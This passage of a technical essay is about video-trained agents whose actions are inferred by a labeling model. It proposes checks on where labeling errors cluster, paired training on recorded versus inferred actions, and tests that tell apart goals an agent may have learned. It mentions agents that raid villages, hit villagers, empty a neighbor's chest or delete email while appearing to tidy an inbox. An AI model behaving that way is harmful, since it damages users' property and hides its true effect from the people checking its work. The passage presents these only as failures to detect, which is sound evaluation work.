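Comparing separately trained models is a more promising way to detect labeling errors if the errors occur mainly in unfamiliar situations, where such models tend to disagree. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that predict how an environment will change, says that errors in inferred actions accumulate "precisely at distribution edges", meaning in situations at the margins of the training data, but it cites no experiment for this.

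Choi and colleagues found that further training on Battlefield 6 made their general labeling model more accurate there, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of its trouble with that game. In Ogu and the Secret Forest, further training left the model's keyboard accuracy at 27%, about where it had started, so something other than unfamiliarity must make Ogu hard to label.

Liu and colleagues found low accuracy on expert play, but they give no figure for more familiar play, so their result doesn't show whether accuracy is lower on less familiar play.

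Many errors also occur in ordinary situations. VideoAgentTrek's first model missed most presses of keys such as Enter, even in recordings much like those it had trained on. Chu and colleagues also mention that inverse dynamics becomes unreliable when several actions lead to the same outcome, and this cause fits such cases better.

The survey's claim seems partly right. Errors can cluster in unfamiliar situations, but also in familiar ones where the action barely changes the picture. An audit of only unusual footage would miss mislabeled presses of the Enter key. A developer could test where errors cluster by sorting recordings with known actions both by how unusual the situation was and by how much the action changed the picture, then checking which better predicts errors.

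### Training twice on the same video

A label audit can't show which errors affect the finished agent. A developer can test this by taking demonstrations with recorded actions, hiding the actions and having a labeling model infer them. The developer then trains one agent on the recorded actions and another on the inferred ones, using the same frames and settings for both. If the agents behave differently, the labels are probably responsible. The developer should train several agents of each kind, because two agents can also differ by chance.

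Ye and colleagues compared true and inferred actions in a block-pushing test, and training on the true actions led to more than three times the success rate. This was a hard case for inferring actions, because the labeling model had learned from a simulation that looked quite different from the video. The test measured only success, so it doesn't show whether bad labels made the robot do anything harmful.

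Most other comparisons change more than the labels. Standard Intelligence's two datasets probably showed different activities. For RoboTryOn, Lee and colleagues compared human videos with teleoperated recordings, but the people and the robot worked at different speeds and with different hands. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers could leave some teleoperated recordings out of the labeling model's training, use the model to infer the commands in them, and then train one policy on the inferred commands and another on the real ones.

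A researcher could run such a test cheaply in Minecraft with material that OpenAI has already released. Baker and colleagues collected about 420 hours of house-building play for around $8,000 and did not use it to train the labeling model. The researcher could infer the actions in these recordings, then train one copy of the base policy on the inferred actions and another on the recorded ones. Training the original house-building model took about six hours on 16 GPUs. The researcher could then count how often each agent raids villages, throws away tools or hits villagers, and measure how much it crafts.

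This experiment would show the effects of misread mouse movements and key presses, but not of differences between freelancers and people who post videos, because freelancers from the same pool made both sets of recordings. Both agents would also start from a policy already trained on 70,000 hours of inferred actions, so both could retain errors from that stage. Training both from scratch would avoid this but produce much weaker agents.

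### Situations that separate two goals

If two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, more of the same tests can't tell them apart. Someone has to build a situation in which they lead to different actions, as Jucys and colleagues did by trapping a villager under leaves. The same approach could work for other cases in which the goal is unclear:

| What the agent learned from | Test | What to look for |
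|---|---|---|
| Bookings of a truck that was both the right size and the cheapest | Make the cheapest truck too small | Which truck it books |
| Players opening their own chests | Put a neighbor's chest next to the agent's own | Which chest it empties |
| Workers pressing lids on tubs | Include some loose lids | Whether it reports them or presses them shut |
| People archiving email | Ask it to tidy the inbox | Where the messages end up |

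These tests are proposals. The email test is meant to detect a mislabeled action, while the others are meant to detect a wrong goal. It also shows why testers have to check more than what the screen shows, since an inbox looks equally tidy whether the agent archived the messages or deleted them.

A single run is rarely enough. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, a tester needs about

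$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs. The villager's death occurred in about 30% of episodes, so nine runs would usually reveal it. A behavior that occurs in 5% of runs takes 59, and one that occurs once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. That many runs would take Standard Intelligence's virtual computers seconds, at the rate it reports. A robot that needs two minutes per run would take 100 hours.

A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. To help find the cause, a developer can give the same test to two agents trained on the same video, one with recorded actions and the other with inferred actions. If only the agent trained on inferred actions fails, for example by deleting messages, the labels are the likely cause. If both agents fail, for example by emptying a neighbor's chest, better labels won't fix the problem, and the developer has to change the demonstrations, the instructions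 or what the agent can see.
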